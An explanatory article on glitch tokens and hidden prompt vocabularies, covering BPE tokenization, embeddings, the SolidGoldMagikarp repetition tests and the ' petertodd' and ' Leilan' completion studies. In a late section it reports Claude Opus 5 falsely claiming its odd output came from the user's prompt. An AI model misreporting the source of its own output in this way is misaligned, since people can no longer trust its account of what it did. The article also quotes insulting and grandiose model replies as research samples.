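# Glitch tokens and hidden prompt vocabularies: gibberish inputs with consistent effects

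## Tokens, embeddings and text encoders

A glitch token is a unit of text that makes a language model fail at tasks it does easily with other text, such as repeating a word. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the leading space. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that when asked to repeat it, ChatGPT answered with the word "distribute". Gibberish that makes an image generator produce recognisable pictures is called a hidden vocabulary. Daras and Dimakis found in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) that the made-up words "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, draw birds.

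Glitch tokens and hidden prompt vocabularies both look like nonsense, yet their effects are repeatable. A recurring question in the research is whether they still look like nonsense once the causes are known, and the answer depends on how these systems convert text into numbers.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, parts of words, or a few bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Gage devised in 1994 to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE so that a translation system could handle words missing from its vocabulary. BPE is still in common use, and *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) gives the tokenizers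 of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples.

The procedure first splits every word in a sample of text into single characters. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and records this as a merge rule. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose a corpus contains "goldfan" 50 times, "gold" 20 times and "fan" 10 times. The pair g + o occurs 70 times, in "goldfan" and "gold". The pair f + a occurs 60 times, in "goldfan" and "fan", and d + f occurs 50 times, only in "goldfan". These counts lead to six merges.

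| Merge | Pair joined | Count | "goldfan" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g + o | 70 | go l d f a n |
| 2 | go + l | 70 | gol d f a n |
| 3 | gol + d | 70 | gold f a n |
| 4 | f + a | 60 | gold fa n |
| 5 | fa + n | 60 | gold fan |
| 6 | gold + fan | 50 | goldfan |

Some pairs have tied counts (o + l and l + d also have a count of 70 in the first round). The table breaks ties by taking the first of the top pairs, as the short Python program by Sennrich and colleagues does. A different rule would leave different fragments. The toy example also omits the end-of-word mark that Sennrich and colleagues add to each word.

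The vocabulary now holds thirteen tokens: seven letters and six products of merging. To encode text, the tokenizer splits it into characters again and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. On the toy corpus this turns all 80 words into single tokens, "goldfan" 50 times, "gold" 20 times and "fan" 10 times. The tokens "go", "gol" and "fa" never appear in the encoded text. Each had a top count when BPE created it, but later merges absorbed every occurrence into a longer token. Shao calls the number of times a token remains in the fully encoded text its final exposure. For "gol" the count at creation is 70 and the final exposure is 0. The seven letters also have a final exposure of 0, but the tokenizer needs them to spell out words that its longer tokens don't cover.

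BPE fragments of this sort can still appear in other text. For example, the toy tokenizer splits "golf" into "gol" and "f", and "fad" into "fa" and "d".

Real vocabularies contain many of these leftover fragments. Sennrich and colleagues already mentioned one in a footnote, "safeguar" from "safeguard", but found none in their test data. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives the example "entucky". In *LiteToken* (2026), Sun, Yang and colleagues tried to count such fragments in six tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each token they computed the ratio R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is how often the token occurs by itself in encoded text and F₂ is how often the longer tokens built from it occur. In the toy corpus, "gol" scores 0 and "gold" scores 20/70, or about 0.29.

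A low ratio alone would also catch useful pieces such as "re", so Sun and colleagues required a fragment to have few different neighbours on at least one side as well. For example, " includ" is nearly always followed by "e", "es", "ed" or "ing". Between 4% and 10% of the tokens made up only of ASCII characters (the basic English keyboard set) met both conditions. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which the researchers set differently for different kinds of BPE.

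Most fragments do little harm. A typo can produce one, as when "asssembly" splits into "ass" and the rare fragment "sembly". When Sun and colleagues put such typos in quiz questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points, from above 80.

Most current tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values instead of from letters, so they can encode any string, including nonsense. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of those 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens formed by merges and one special token. Many tokenizers also attach the space before a word to the word's token, so " gold" and "gold" are different tokens with different numbers. This is why " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space.

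### What a model stores for each token

Suppose someone now trains a language model with the toy tokenizer on text in which "gold" and "fan" are common but "goldfan" never occurs. What happens when a user types "goldfan"?

The merge rules apply as before, so the tokenizer returns one token, number 13. The model receives only this number and looks up row 13 in a table. It does not receive "gold" followed by "fan", although both appeared often in its training.

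That table is the input embedding. Each token has one row, a vector (list of numbers) that represents it in all the calculations that follow. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them until they are useful for predicting text. No sentence in the training text uses row 13, so the model never learns what to do with it.

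The token's letters do not help the model either, because the number 13 does not indicate that the token begins with g. A model can spell a token only if training has somehow linked its vector to its letters. One could split the same string into the tokens "gold" and "fan" and feed those to the model, which is called retokenization, but the tokenizer will not do this by itself.

At the other end of the model stands a second table, the output embedding. Once the layers of the network have processed the input, they leave a vector h for the next position. The model scores each token i by multiplying h with that token's output vector uᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

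sᵢ = uᵢ · h,  pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A model can therefore repeat a token only if the token's input vector carries enough information to identify it and its output vector fits h well enough to give it the highest score. An untrained token can fail either condition.

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one table for both jobs, so uᵢ is the input vector of token i. Press and Wolf recommended tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). It saves memory, and it improved predictions in their experiments. GPT-2 has tied embeddings. Larger models mostly keep two tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters as examples. Tying remains common in smaller models, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) includes Llama-3.2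 and Gemma-3 among its examples.

This difference affects what a token's vector can reveal about its training. With separate input and output tables, a token that never occurs in the training text gets no training signal as an input, but as an output it counts as a wrong answer at every step. Tied embeddings combine the effects of both roles in one vector, and the output role dominates. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the model OLMo-1B after fitting a linear map between the tables. The tied table had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.72 with the untied model's output table and 0.53 with its input table. The two versions also differed in their training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern.

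### Why the tokenizer and the model get different text

Ordinary practice can lead to mishaps like the "goldfan" one. A tokenizer has to exist before training begins, because the model needs one embedding row for every token. Developers therefore build it first, with a separate algorithm and usually on a smaller collection of text, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes. They may then filter the model's training text more strictly, or another team may reuse the tokenizer for its own model. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that filtering was a possible and partial explanation for the glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, with the tokenizer built on web text and the models trained on a more heavily curated selection.

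GPT-J and Phi-2 both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found many more under-trained tokens in them than in GPT-2 itself. They found very few in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing a tokenizer. But the OLMo models, which reuse GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and were trained on other text, have a much higher rate of under-trained tokens than GPT-NeoX, as one would expect if a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's causes them.

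An under-trained token is one that appeared rarely or never in a model's training. The term refers to a cause, while "glitch token" refers to a behaviour, and the two terms cover different sets of tokens. Counts of glitch tokens therefore depend on the test used. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length in characters. By this test, 22,026 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are glitch tokens, 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo looked for severe under-training in the earlier Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, and confirmed 556 tokens.

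### From a prompt to a picture

"Apoploe vesrreaitais" is a prompt for a different kind of system, an image generator. Image generators use a text encoder, a network that converts a prompt's tokens into vectors that summarize the whole prompt. DALL-E 2 used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on images paired with their captions. CLIP's training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart, so the vector of a caption about birds ends up close to the vectors of bird pictures.

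The drawing is the work of a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little of the noise at each step, and the text vectors steer the removal. DALL-E 2 used a technique with the name classifier-free guidance: at each step the model makes one estimate of the noise with the prompt (ε_c) and one without it (ε₀), and then exaggerates the difference,

ε = ε₀ + w (ε_c − ε₀), with w greater than 1.

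Whatever distinguishes the prompt's vector from no prompt at all, the picture gets more of it.

No step in this chain checks whether the prompt contains real words. CLIP also has a BPE tokenizer, which splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from its vocabulary. Each piece has a row in the embedding table, and the encoder computes a vector from them as it would for any caption. That vector is closer to those of some ordinary captions than to others. Unless a filter blocks forbidden content, the generator then always produces a picture. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the vector of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lies close to the vector of "bird". They could send prompts to DALL-E 2 but could not inspect its internals, so they did not measure the distance.

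In the toy model, "goldfan" is a single token whose vector received little training. A made-up word is instead split into several tokens, which may all be well trained from their use in other words, and only their combination is new. An explanation that works for glitch tokens therefore may not apply to hidden vocabularies.

### Senses of "meaningless" and "consistent"

People who call one of these strings meaningless may mean that human readers find no word in it, as with "Apoploe vesrreaitais". They may also mean that training left nothing in the model that connects the string with anything else, or that the string and its effect have no discoverable cause.

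The toy corpus shows that a string can make sense to a reader when a model has learned nothing about it, and that a model's trouble with a string can have a known cause even then. An English reader might take "goldfan" to mean a person fond of gold, but a model whose training text lacked the word has learned nothing about it, and that absence completely explains the model's trouble. The reverse can happen with "gol", which looks like a scrap to the reader even though a model whose training text was full of golf has learned a good deal about that token. A study of any such string therefore needs to establish where it came from, whether it still looks like nonsense to someone who knows the source, whether the model's weights encode anything about it, and whether removing any proposed cause removes the effect.

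"Consistent" is also ambiguous. A model might fail to repeat a certain token every time but produce something different on each occasion, such as an evasion, an unrelated word or an insult. Neglect in training could be enough to explain that. Producing the same content each time is a stronger result, because the content has to come from somewhere, whether the string itself or the wording of the request around it. Changing the prompt would help show which. Repeating the same prompt can be less informative, because a language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the model should always choose the one with the highest score. Ten identical answers to the same prompt at temperature zero are therefore what one would expect of any input. Image generators start from fresh noise for every picture, so birds that keep appearing are harder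 to dismiss, but judging the result still requires knowing how many pictures were generated, how many showed birds, and whether another prompt of random letters would have produced birds as often.

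## What glitch tokens did when models were asked to repeat them

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in early 2023, while building a tool that searches for prompts likely to make a model produce a chosen output. The search adjusts embeddings in small steps, so they wanted to know how the embeddings were arranged. They ran k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, each gathered around its own average, called the centroid.

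Many of the clusters grouped tokens of related meaning. To identify each cluster's theme, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centroid. They expected a token typical of the cluster, but the same few strings kept appearing across runs, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Usually the string didn't belong to the cluster whose centroid it was nearest to. In GPT-J, for example, these tokens lay close to the average of the whole vocabulary, so one of them could be the nearest token to many centroids while belonging to only one cluster.

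Web searches for the strings turned up nothing substantial. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked ChatGPT about them, and its strange answers led them to the repetition test.

### A sweep of the whole vocabulary

Clustering could only suggest which tokens might cause trouble, so Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share to find out how many did. They put the tokens into requests like "Please repeat back the string" and sent these to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with the temperature at 0. ChatGPT was less suitable because it had no temperature setting and changed from day to day.

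A program compared each reply with the token, ignoring differences in capitals and quotation marks. The model repeated the vast majority of tokens without trouble, though it capitalized some and spelled others out with hyphens. Rumbelow and Watkins gave the few thousand remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, and dropped the tokens it got right. They ended with 374 tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. A token stayed on this list only if both models failed to repeat it, which guards against flukes but misses tokens that only one model failed to repeat.

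They classed 241 of the 374 as "merely confused". These are often pieces of familiar words that seldom stand alone, like the BPE fragments that merging leaves behind. When asked to repeat "bsite", "ignty" and "ysics", ChatGPT answered "website", "sovereignty" and "physics". It could easily produce the fragments themselves with other prompts. A model that supplies the right word for a fragment has learned something about it, so these tokens are unlikely to be meaningless to the model.

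Rumbelow and Watkins called the other 133 or so "truly weird" because they made ChatGPT stall or answer with something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta give an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply. They acknowledged that the category has no sharp border, and they soon extended their list to 141. Twenty-four of the 141 are control characters, which are invisible codes, but the list also includes readable English words run together, such as "DeliveryDate", "TextColor", "inventoryQuantity" and "SpaceEngineers".

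### What the models answered

The replies of davinci-instruct-beta varied a great deal. These are examples of the main kinds.

| Kind of reply | Token in the request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several tokens | "I can't hear you." |
| A different word | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" |
| A different glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Misspelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
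| False pronunciation | "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Talk of security | several tokens | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Non sequitur | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

Some of the more ominous replies came from prompts with the token " petertodd", which Watkins went on to study separately.

Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve wordings of the request, which differed only in small ways, such as the position of "please" or the type of quotation mark. For " Dragonbound", all twelve produced the single word "Deity". The only other token with such consistent replies was "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which the model simply cut short. For the remaining tokens, the model failed to repeat the string far more consistently than it gave any particular reply.

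ChatGPT was more consistent at first. Over many attempts, it answered "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp", "182" to " TheNitromeFan" and "Followers" to " Smartstocks". A couple of weeks later it answered "406" to " Smartstocks", and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark. The string was the same each time, so the change must have come from the model or the software around it, and "Followers" can't be taken as the meaning of " Smartstocks".

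Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, estimated that the fragment " newcom" appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of replies they had collected from davinci-instruct-beta. The model might answer that the string was " newcom", or call the user a "newcommer". The models could repeat " newcom" itself without difficulty. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" (from "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer") also recurred, but much less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the " newcom" pattern when given the same glitch tokens.

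The reply " newcom" looks like a default that this particular model produced when a request gave it little information. Dozens of unrelated tokens could trigger it, so it is unlikely to express the meaning of any one of them. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether " newcom" had a privileged position in GPT-3's embedding space, but they could not check because they had no access to the embeddings.

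Other replies seemed related to the token. "InstoreAndOnline" produced "Institute" and "Instruction", and " Skydragon" produced "Dragons". If the tokens' vectors carried no information, these overlaps would be luck. The model may instead have learned a little about some of these tokens, but not enough to copy them. A few striking pairs picked out of thousands of replies are weak evidence of a general pattern, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

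The tone of the replies also depended on the model. GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were not trained to follow instructions, mostly produced blander evasions and many apologies. Occasionally GPT2-xl, a large version of GPT-2, produced the claim that it was the most powerful being in the world. The insults and grandiose claims can be read as showing how each model continues a prompt it can't interpret.

### Different answers at temperature zero

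With many glitch tokens, the same request produced different replies even at temperature 0, where the reply should always be the same. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta answered "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins rarely repeated a request more than 15 times, so they may have missed other replies.

They guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A large model runs its sums on many processors at once, and the order of addition can differ between runs.

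Usually this doesn't change which token is chosen, because the best-scoring token leads by a wide margin. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny error can swap them. The two answers to " guiActiveUn" are the same up to "You are", then one continues with "not" and the other with "a". Each later word depends on the ones before it, so a tiny difference in one score leads to a different sentence.

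The explanation is plausible but still a guess. People with inside knowledge of GPT told Rumbelow and Watkins that such errors were known but rare, and a token that gives the model little information might well leave several replies with similar scores. A direct test would compare the scores of the leading candidates at the point where the answers diverge. Varying output is also not a reliable sign of a glitch token, since any prompt that produces a near tie could have the same effect.

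### Random strings as a control

To repeat a string on request, a model must both follow an instruction and copy the string. GPT-2 and GPT-J were bad at following instructions, so their failures on such requests were weak evidence about glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore gave them a three-shot prompt, which contains three worked examples and leaves a fourth for the model to finish. Each example had a string, a ">" sign and the string again. The strings were "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", chosen to cover capitals, lowercase letters, digits and a leading space. A model that recognised the pattern only had to copy the fourth string.

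They ran this on 85 glitch tokens, 100 randomly chosen English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that all three models copied random nonsense well, and GPT2-small copied it better than it copied English words. Looking like gibberish therefore doesn't explain why the models failed to repeat glitch tokens. A model receives a random string as several short, familiar tokens, which it can copy one by one, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token with no familiar parts to copy.

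Many common English words are single tokens, and GPT-J repeated every word in the test, so being a single token isn't enough to cause a failure. Something more specific about the 85 tokens must make them hard to repeat.

GPT2-xl repeated more than twice as many of the glitch tokens as GPT-J, although GPT-J is much bigger and both use the same tokenizer. So whether a string is a glitch token depends on the model. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that differences in the models' embeddings or training might explain the gap, and one of their hypotheses was that tokens closer to the centre of the embedding space are harder to repeat.

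Rumbelow and Watkins picked the 85 tokens because they already knew them to be anomalous, so the percentages are not failure rates for odd tokens in general. The comparison with the control strings is still fair, because the prompts differed only in the final string.

### Broader tests and larger counts

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the detection tool GlitchHunter, tested models on spelling and length as well as repetition. Tang and colleagues reused all three tasks.

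These tests find far more glitch tokens than the 2023 sweep. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, has 29,451 by this count, or 11.9% of its vocabulary. Across the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested, the share ranges from 11.9% to 19.5%, compared with the 0.7% that Rumbelow and Watkins ended up with.

Most of that gap probably reflects differences in the tests. Rumbelow and Watkins ignored capitalization errors and counted a token only if two models failed to repeat it. Tang and colleagues tested each model separately and required a byte-for-byte match in the repetition task. Spelling and counting are also harder than copying for a system that receives a number in place of letters. A model can use a word correctly in a sentence and still miscount its characters. Tokens on which a model failed only the length task made up 15% to 29% of each model's glitch tokens. Without that task, the totals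 would be lower but still many times larger than the early figure.

Whether a token glitches also depends on the model, not only on the string. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have identical vocabularies of 128,256 tokens, but the smaller model failed on 22,026 of them and the larger on 15,878. At least 6,148 strings are therefore glitch tokens in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Size may be the reason, though GPT-J did worse than the smaller GPT2-xl.

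### Do the newest models still have them?

On 14 February 2023, within days of publishing their findings, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. They could still get very strange behaviour from the davinci-instruct model in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models. They were observing from outside, so their note doesn't show what OpenAI had changed, and a developer can stop one well-known string from causing trouble without fixing the others.

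Glitch tokens clearly still exist in openly available models, since Tang and colleagues checked the whole vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B and of two Gemma 4 models. They also write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, whose weights are closed. For those models they rely on other people's reports, some of which are much weaker than others.

The case for GPT-5 is the best of the three because it involves an actual failure to repeat a string. Asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". This is recognisably the same failure as with " SolidGoldMagikarp", except that the wrong answer is close in meaning to the right one. GPT-5 seems to have picked up roughly what the string means without being able to reproduce it.

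For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". Language models can get stuck repeating themselves after ordinary input, so a loop in the output is not evidence of a glitch token unless someone traces it to a particular token in the prompt. A single forum report is also weak evidence for a claim about a whole model.

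Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a different effect, which Claude Opus 5 showed when given the plain English phrase "see the below" with a dash on the next line. The model often wrote text that read like the missing part of the user's message, such as questions from an imaginary user or whole conversations. When the phrase was changed to "see the math proof below", it wrote a proof. Hruss first suspected that the model was leaking other people's prompts, then concluded that it was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt. Base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants, behave this way.

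Attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. One commenter got it about 70% of the time after correcting the type of dash. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through its API. *What Claude Saw Below*, a second account of the same trick, also describes it as a prompt that indicates more text will follow but then breaks off.

Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"*, measured a closely related effect with 1,369 calls to the model. A message containing only three hyphens sometimes produced an essay or short story. Replies averaged 1,326 tokens, compared with 96 for two hyphens, to which the model correctly replied that the message looked empty. Three hyphens make a dividing line in Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text, but two hyphens do not. The heading mark "##" had an even stronger effect. Both marks are common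 in web documents, so neither is a neglected token.

Two further tests in the blog support the idea that the model was continuing an unfinished document. Given the broken sentence "The quick brown fo", the model pointed out in all 12 trials that the text had been cut off. When a title inside a document header broke off the same way, it continued the document. In the second test, a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) that described a chat with a user removed the effect. A system prompt would not change an under-trained embedding. At least 7 of every 12 replies to the three hyphens were documents without a system prompt, compared with none of 24 with this one.

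This is a hobbyist's blog, and Claude Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, with a model from OpenAI checking the statistics. Many of the comparisons rest on a dozen trials each, but the contrast between none of 24 and more than half is large, and it fits what Hruss saw. These reports document confusion about where a user's message ends. Claude Opus 5 may well have glitch tokens of the older kind too, but the reports aren't evidence of that, because none of them records the model failing when asked to repeat an unusual token.

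### Why a failed repetition does not identify its cause

Repetition tests are good at finding tokens that cause trouble. They need no access to a model's weights, and a program can run them on an entire vocabulary. But quite different faults lead to the same wrong answer.

The error may come from the token's input vector or its output vector. A model with good vectors for "bsite" could also answer "website" because its training text almost always had the longer word.

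Researchers can try to separate faults in a token's input vector from faults in its output vector by varying the prompt. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "龍喚士", another glitch token, it sometimes produced " Dragonbound". When they asked it to repeat " Dragonbound", it produced "Deity". The model could therefore write the string, but this doesn't establish that the fault is only on the input side, because the printed reply doesn't show which tokens the model used. It may have used the single token " Dragonbound", or built the same string from smaller, better-trained tokens such as " Dragon" and "bound". In the second case, the output vector of " Dragonbound" could be as useless as its input vector.

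Asking the model for an explanation doesn't help either. When Hruss asked Claude Opus 5 why it had written its odd replies, the model consistently claimed that the text had been in the user's prompt, which was false. To learn why a token fails, researchers need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the text used to train the tokenizer and the model, or the model's embeddings.

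## Free completions and the readings of ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'

During the repetition tests in January 2023, Watkins added the word "immediately" to his usual request and sent it to davinci-instruct-beta with the token " petertodd". The reply spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" one hyphenated letter at a time. The new wording produced nothing noteworthy with the other glitch tokens. Over the next few months, Watkins collected poems, stories and descriptions for " petertodd" and another token, " Leilan", and reported on them in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023).

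The token " petertodd" is the name of a Bitcoin developer, and " Leilan" is the name of a character in Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Watkins stressed that he was writing about a token, not about any person, and the completions don't show what the developer is like.

A poorly trained vector can explain why a model fails to repeat a token, but Watkins wanted to know why " petertodd" led to such specific content. He doubted that the model's mathematics would ever fully explain this.

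### The models and the prompts

Watkins mainly used three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, davinci-instruct-beta from the repetition tests, and text-davinci-003. The last was more polite, and according to Watkins its training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model using people's judgements of its replies.

He collected 250 completions for a typical prompt, at temperature 0.7, and published the logs. Some prompts were open, such as "Please write a poem about petertodd," while others suggested an answer. In several simulated interviews he addressed the token as a deity, or as a "linguistic entity" that had surfaced inside an advanced AI. He admitted that the boastful replies to the "linguistic entity" prompt were not that surprising.

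### Themes for " petertodd"

Watkins saw " petertodd" as a kind of universal antagonist in davinci and davinci-instruct-beta. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta what the deal was with the token, it often answered as if he had asked about another word, such as "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". Its poems were mostly bleak, though a smaller share were cheerful and some were about cryptocurrency. He gave no count of each kind. He estimated that almost 20% of 250 stories beginning "This is the tale of petertodd and" involved someone trying to rule or destroy the world. Entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, also came up repeatedly.

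He then asked the same model which character from a given book, series or mythology was most closely related to the token. For *The Lord of the Rings*, 78 of 250 answers were Sauron and 71 were Gollum. For *Harry Potter*, Voldemort led with 89, ahead of Dumbledore with 25, and for *Doctor Who* the Master had 151. Villains led all three lists, but Watkins did not compare these counts with those for another name. Some answers may simply reflect fame. The top three Hindu deities, Shiva (58), Vishnu (48) and Brahma (41), are among the best-known gods in Hinduism.

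With text-davinci-003, the villains mostly disappeared. The names it produced most often included Snape, C-3PO and Prospero. Watkins showed this list to GPT-4 as well, and it identified wisdom combined with isolation as the unifying theme.

### Themes for " Leilan"

Watkins read " Leilan" as a mother goddess in all three models. His best evidence came from the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of", which he ran 500 times on each of the two tuned models and also on davinci. These are the shares of completions that mentioned each theme.

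| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| War | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| Love | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

"Goddess" is the most common theme in every column, so Watkins did not get it by picking a few good examples. But the word "archetype" in the prompt encourages mythological answers, and he did not report running the same prompt with an invented name. The moon, common in the poems about " Leilan", hardly appears here.

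The poems allow a fairer comparison between the two tokens because the prompts differed only in the name. Watkins gave davinci-instruct-beta the request "Please write a poem about" followed by each token. The " petertodd" poems were mostly dark, while the " Leilan" poems portrayed a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. The sound of the names might explain part of the difference, since Watkins later noticed that text-davinci-003 tended to praise the beauty of made-up characters with female-sounding names and the courage of those with male-sounding ones.

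He also came to see the two tokens as a pair of opposites. In stories that mentioned both, they were often twin deities of light and dark, but in others they were lovers, siblings or allies. If all of these relationships count as signs of "duality", the reading is hard to prove wrong.

### Poems about the wrong subject

When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", it usually announced a poem about something else. In 2,000 attempts, 1,042 poems mentioned " Leilan", 488 " Pyrrha", 485 " Skydragon" and 168 " Tsukuyomi", all of them unusual tokens. Only 12 (0.6%, misprinted as 6% in the post) mentioned " petertodd".

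He returned to this puzzle in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024). He combined 96 ways of phrasing the request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to dad jokes, to make 4,608 prompts. Each prompt ended just after "Sure, here is a [kind of text] about", and he recorded the five highest-scoring next tokens.

He converted the scores into rough probabilities by treating those five tokens as the only options. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each averaged 0.22, followed by " Pyrrha" at 0.11. A check against 1,000 ordinary completions indicated that the real probabilities were about half as large.

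This is the most systematic of his experiments, because it counted every prompt and did not rely on a reader's judgment. The change of subject persisted across many wordings, although the wording influenced which name came up. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to " Leilan", and a request for a warning to help with world domination led to Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics.

Watkins thought the model treated " petertodd" and " Leilan" almost as two aspects of the same thing. But he had also noted that prompts with many other glitch tokens also produce a glitch token from a small set. If the model can't tell several poorly trained tokens apart, it may output whichever of them it can write most easily, and the two names need have no deeper connection. Running the 4,608 prompts with other glitch tokens would have tested this, but he only reported running them with " petertodd".

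### Whether the wording supplied the themes

Watkins noticed that text-davinci-003 often connected " petertodd" with artificial intelligence, and here he did use controls. One was " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the name of another Bitcoin developer, and the other was "petertogg", a lookalike he made up. The table gives the share of completions that involved AI.

| Prompt | " petertodd" | " gmaxwell" | "petertogg" |
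|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me something reassuring about … | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| What do you get when you cross … with language? | about 35% | 6% | about 4% |
| What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

With around 250 completions per prompt, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the prompt wording alone didn't produce the AI theme. Being a glitch token with a Bitcoin background wasn't enough to produce it either, although a single comparison token is weak evidence for that.

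The theme may not be special to " petertodd", though. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it associated with " Leilan", 62% of the completions mentioned AI. Only 3.2% of davinci-instruct-beta's completions mentioned AI or robotics. He gave no control figures for this prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 62% was due to the word "technology" in the prompt.

Later training evidently matters too. At temperature 0, the two older models called " petertodd" an anti-hero archetype, while text-davinci-003 called it a hero. Watkins attributed the reversal to RLHF, though the finished models he compared may have differed in other ways. The result still shows that the token's villainous tone can vary between models.

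### The reader's part

Watkins got some of the most dramatic material by feeding davinci's output back into the prompt. He asked the model what " petertodd" would be if it were an astronomical object, and one completion called it "a self-modifying loop". The phrase caught his attention, so he copied the opening lines of that completion into the prompt and generated more. The new prompt reliably produced malevolent ramblings, which he quoted at length. These outputs show how davinci continues a text that is already strange.

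A commenter pointed out that some of these lines were old jokes about the actor Chuck Norris with the name changed. Another thought the model was producing more or less random garbage because it had not been trained on the token, and he was wary of reading much into "these tarot cards". A third reader, whose name resembled the token, listed several links between the themes and his life. Watkins found that the reader's username splits into different tokens, so those links were very probably coincidence.

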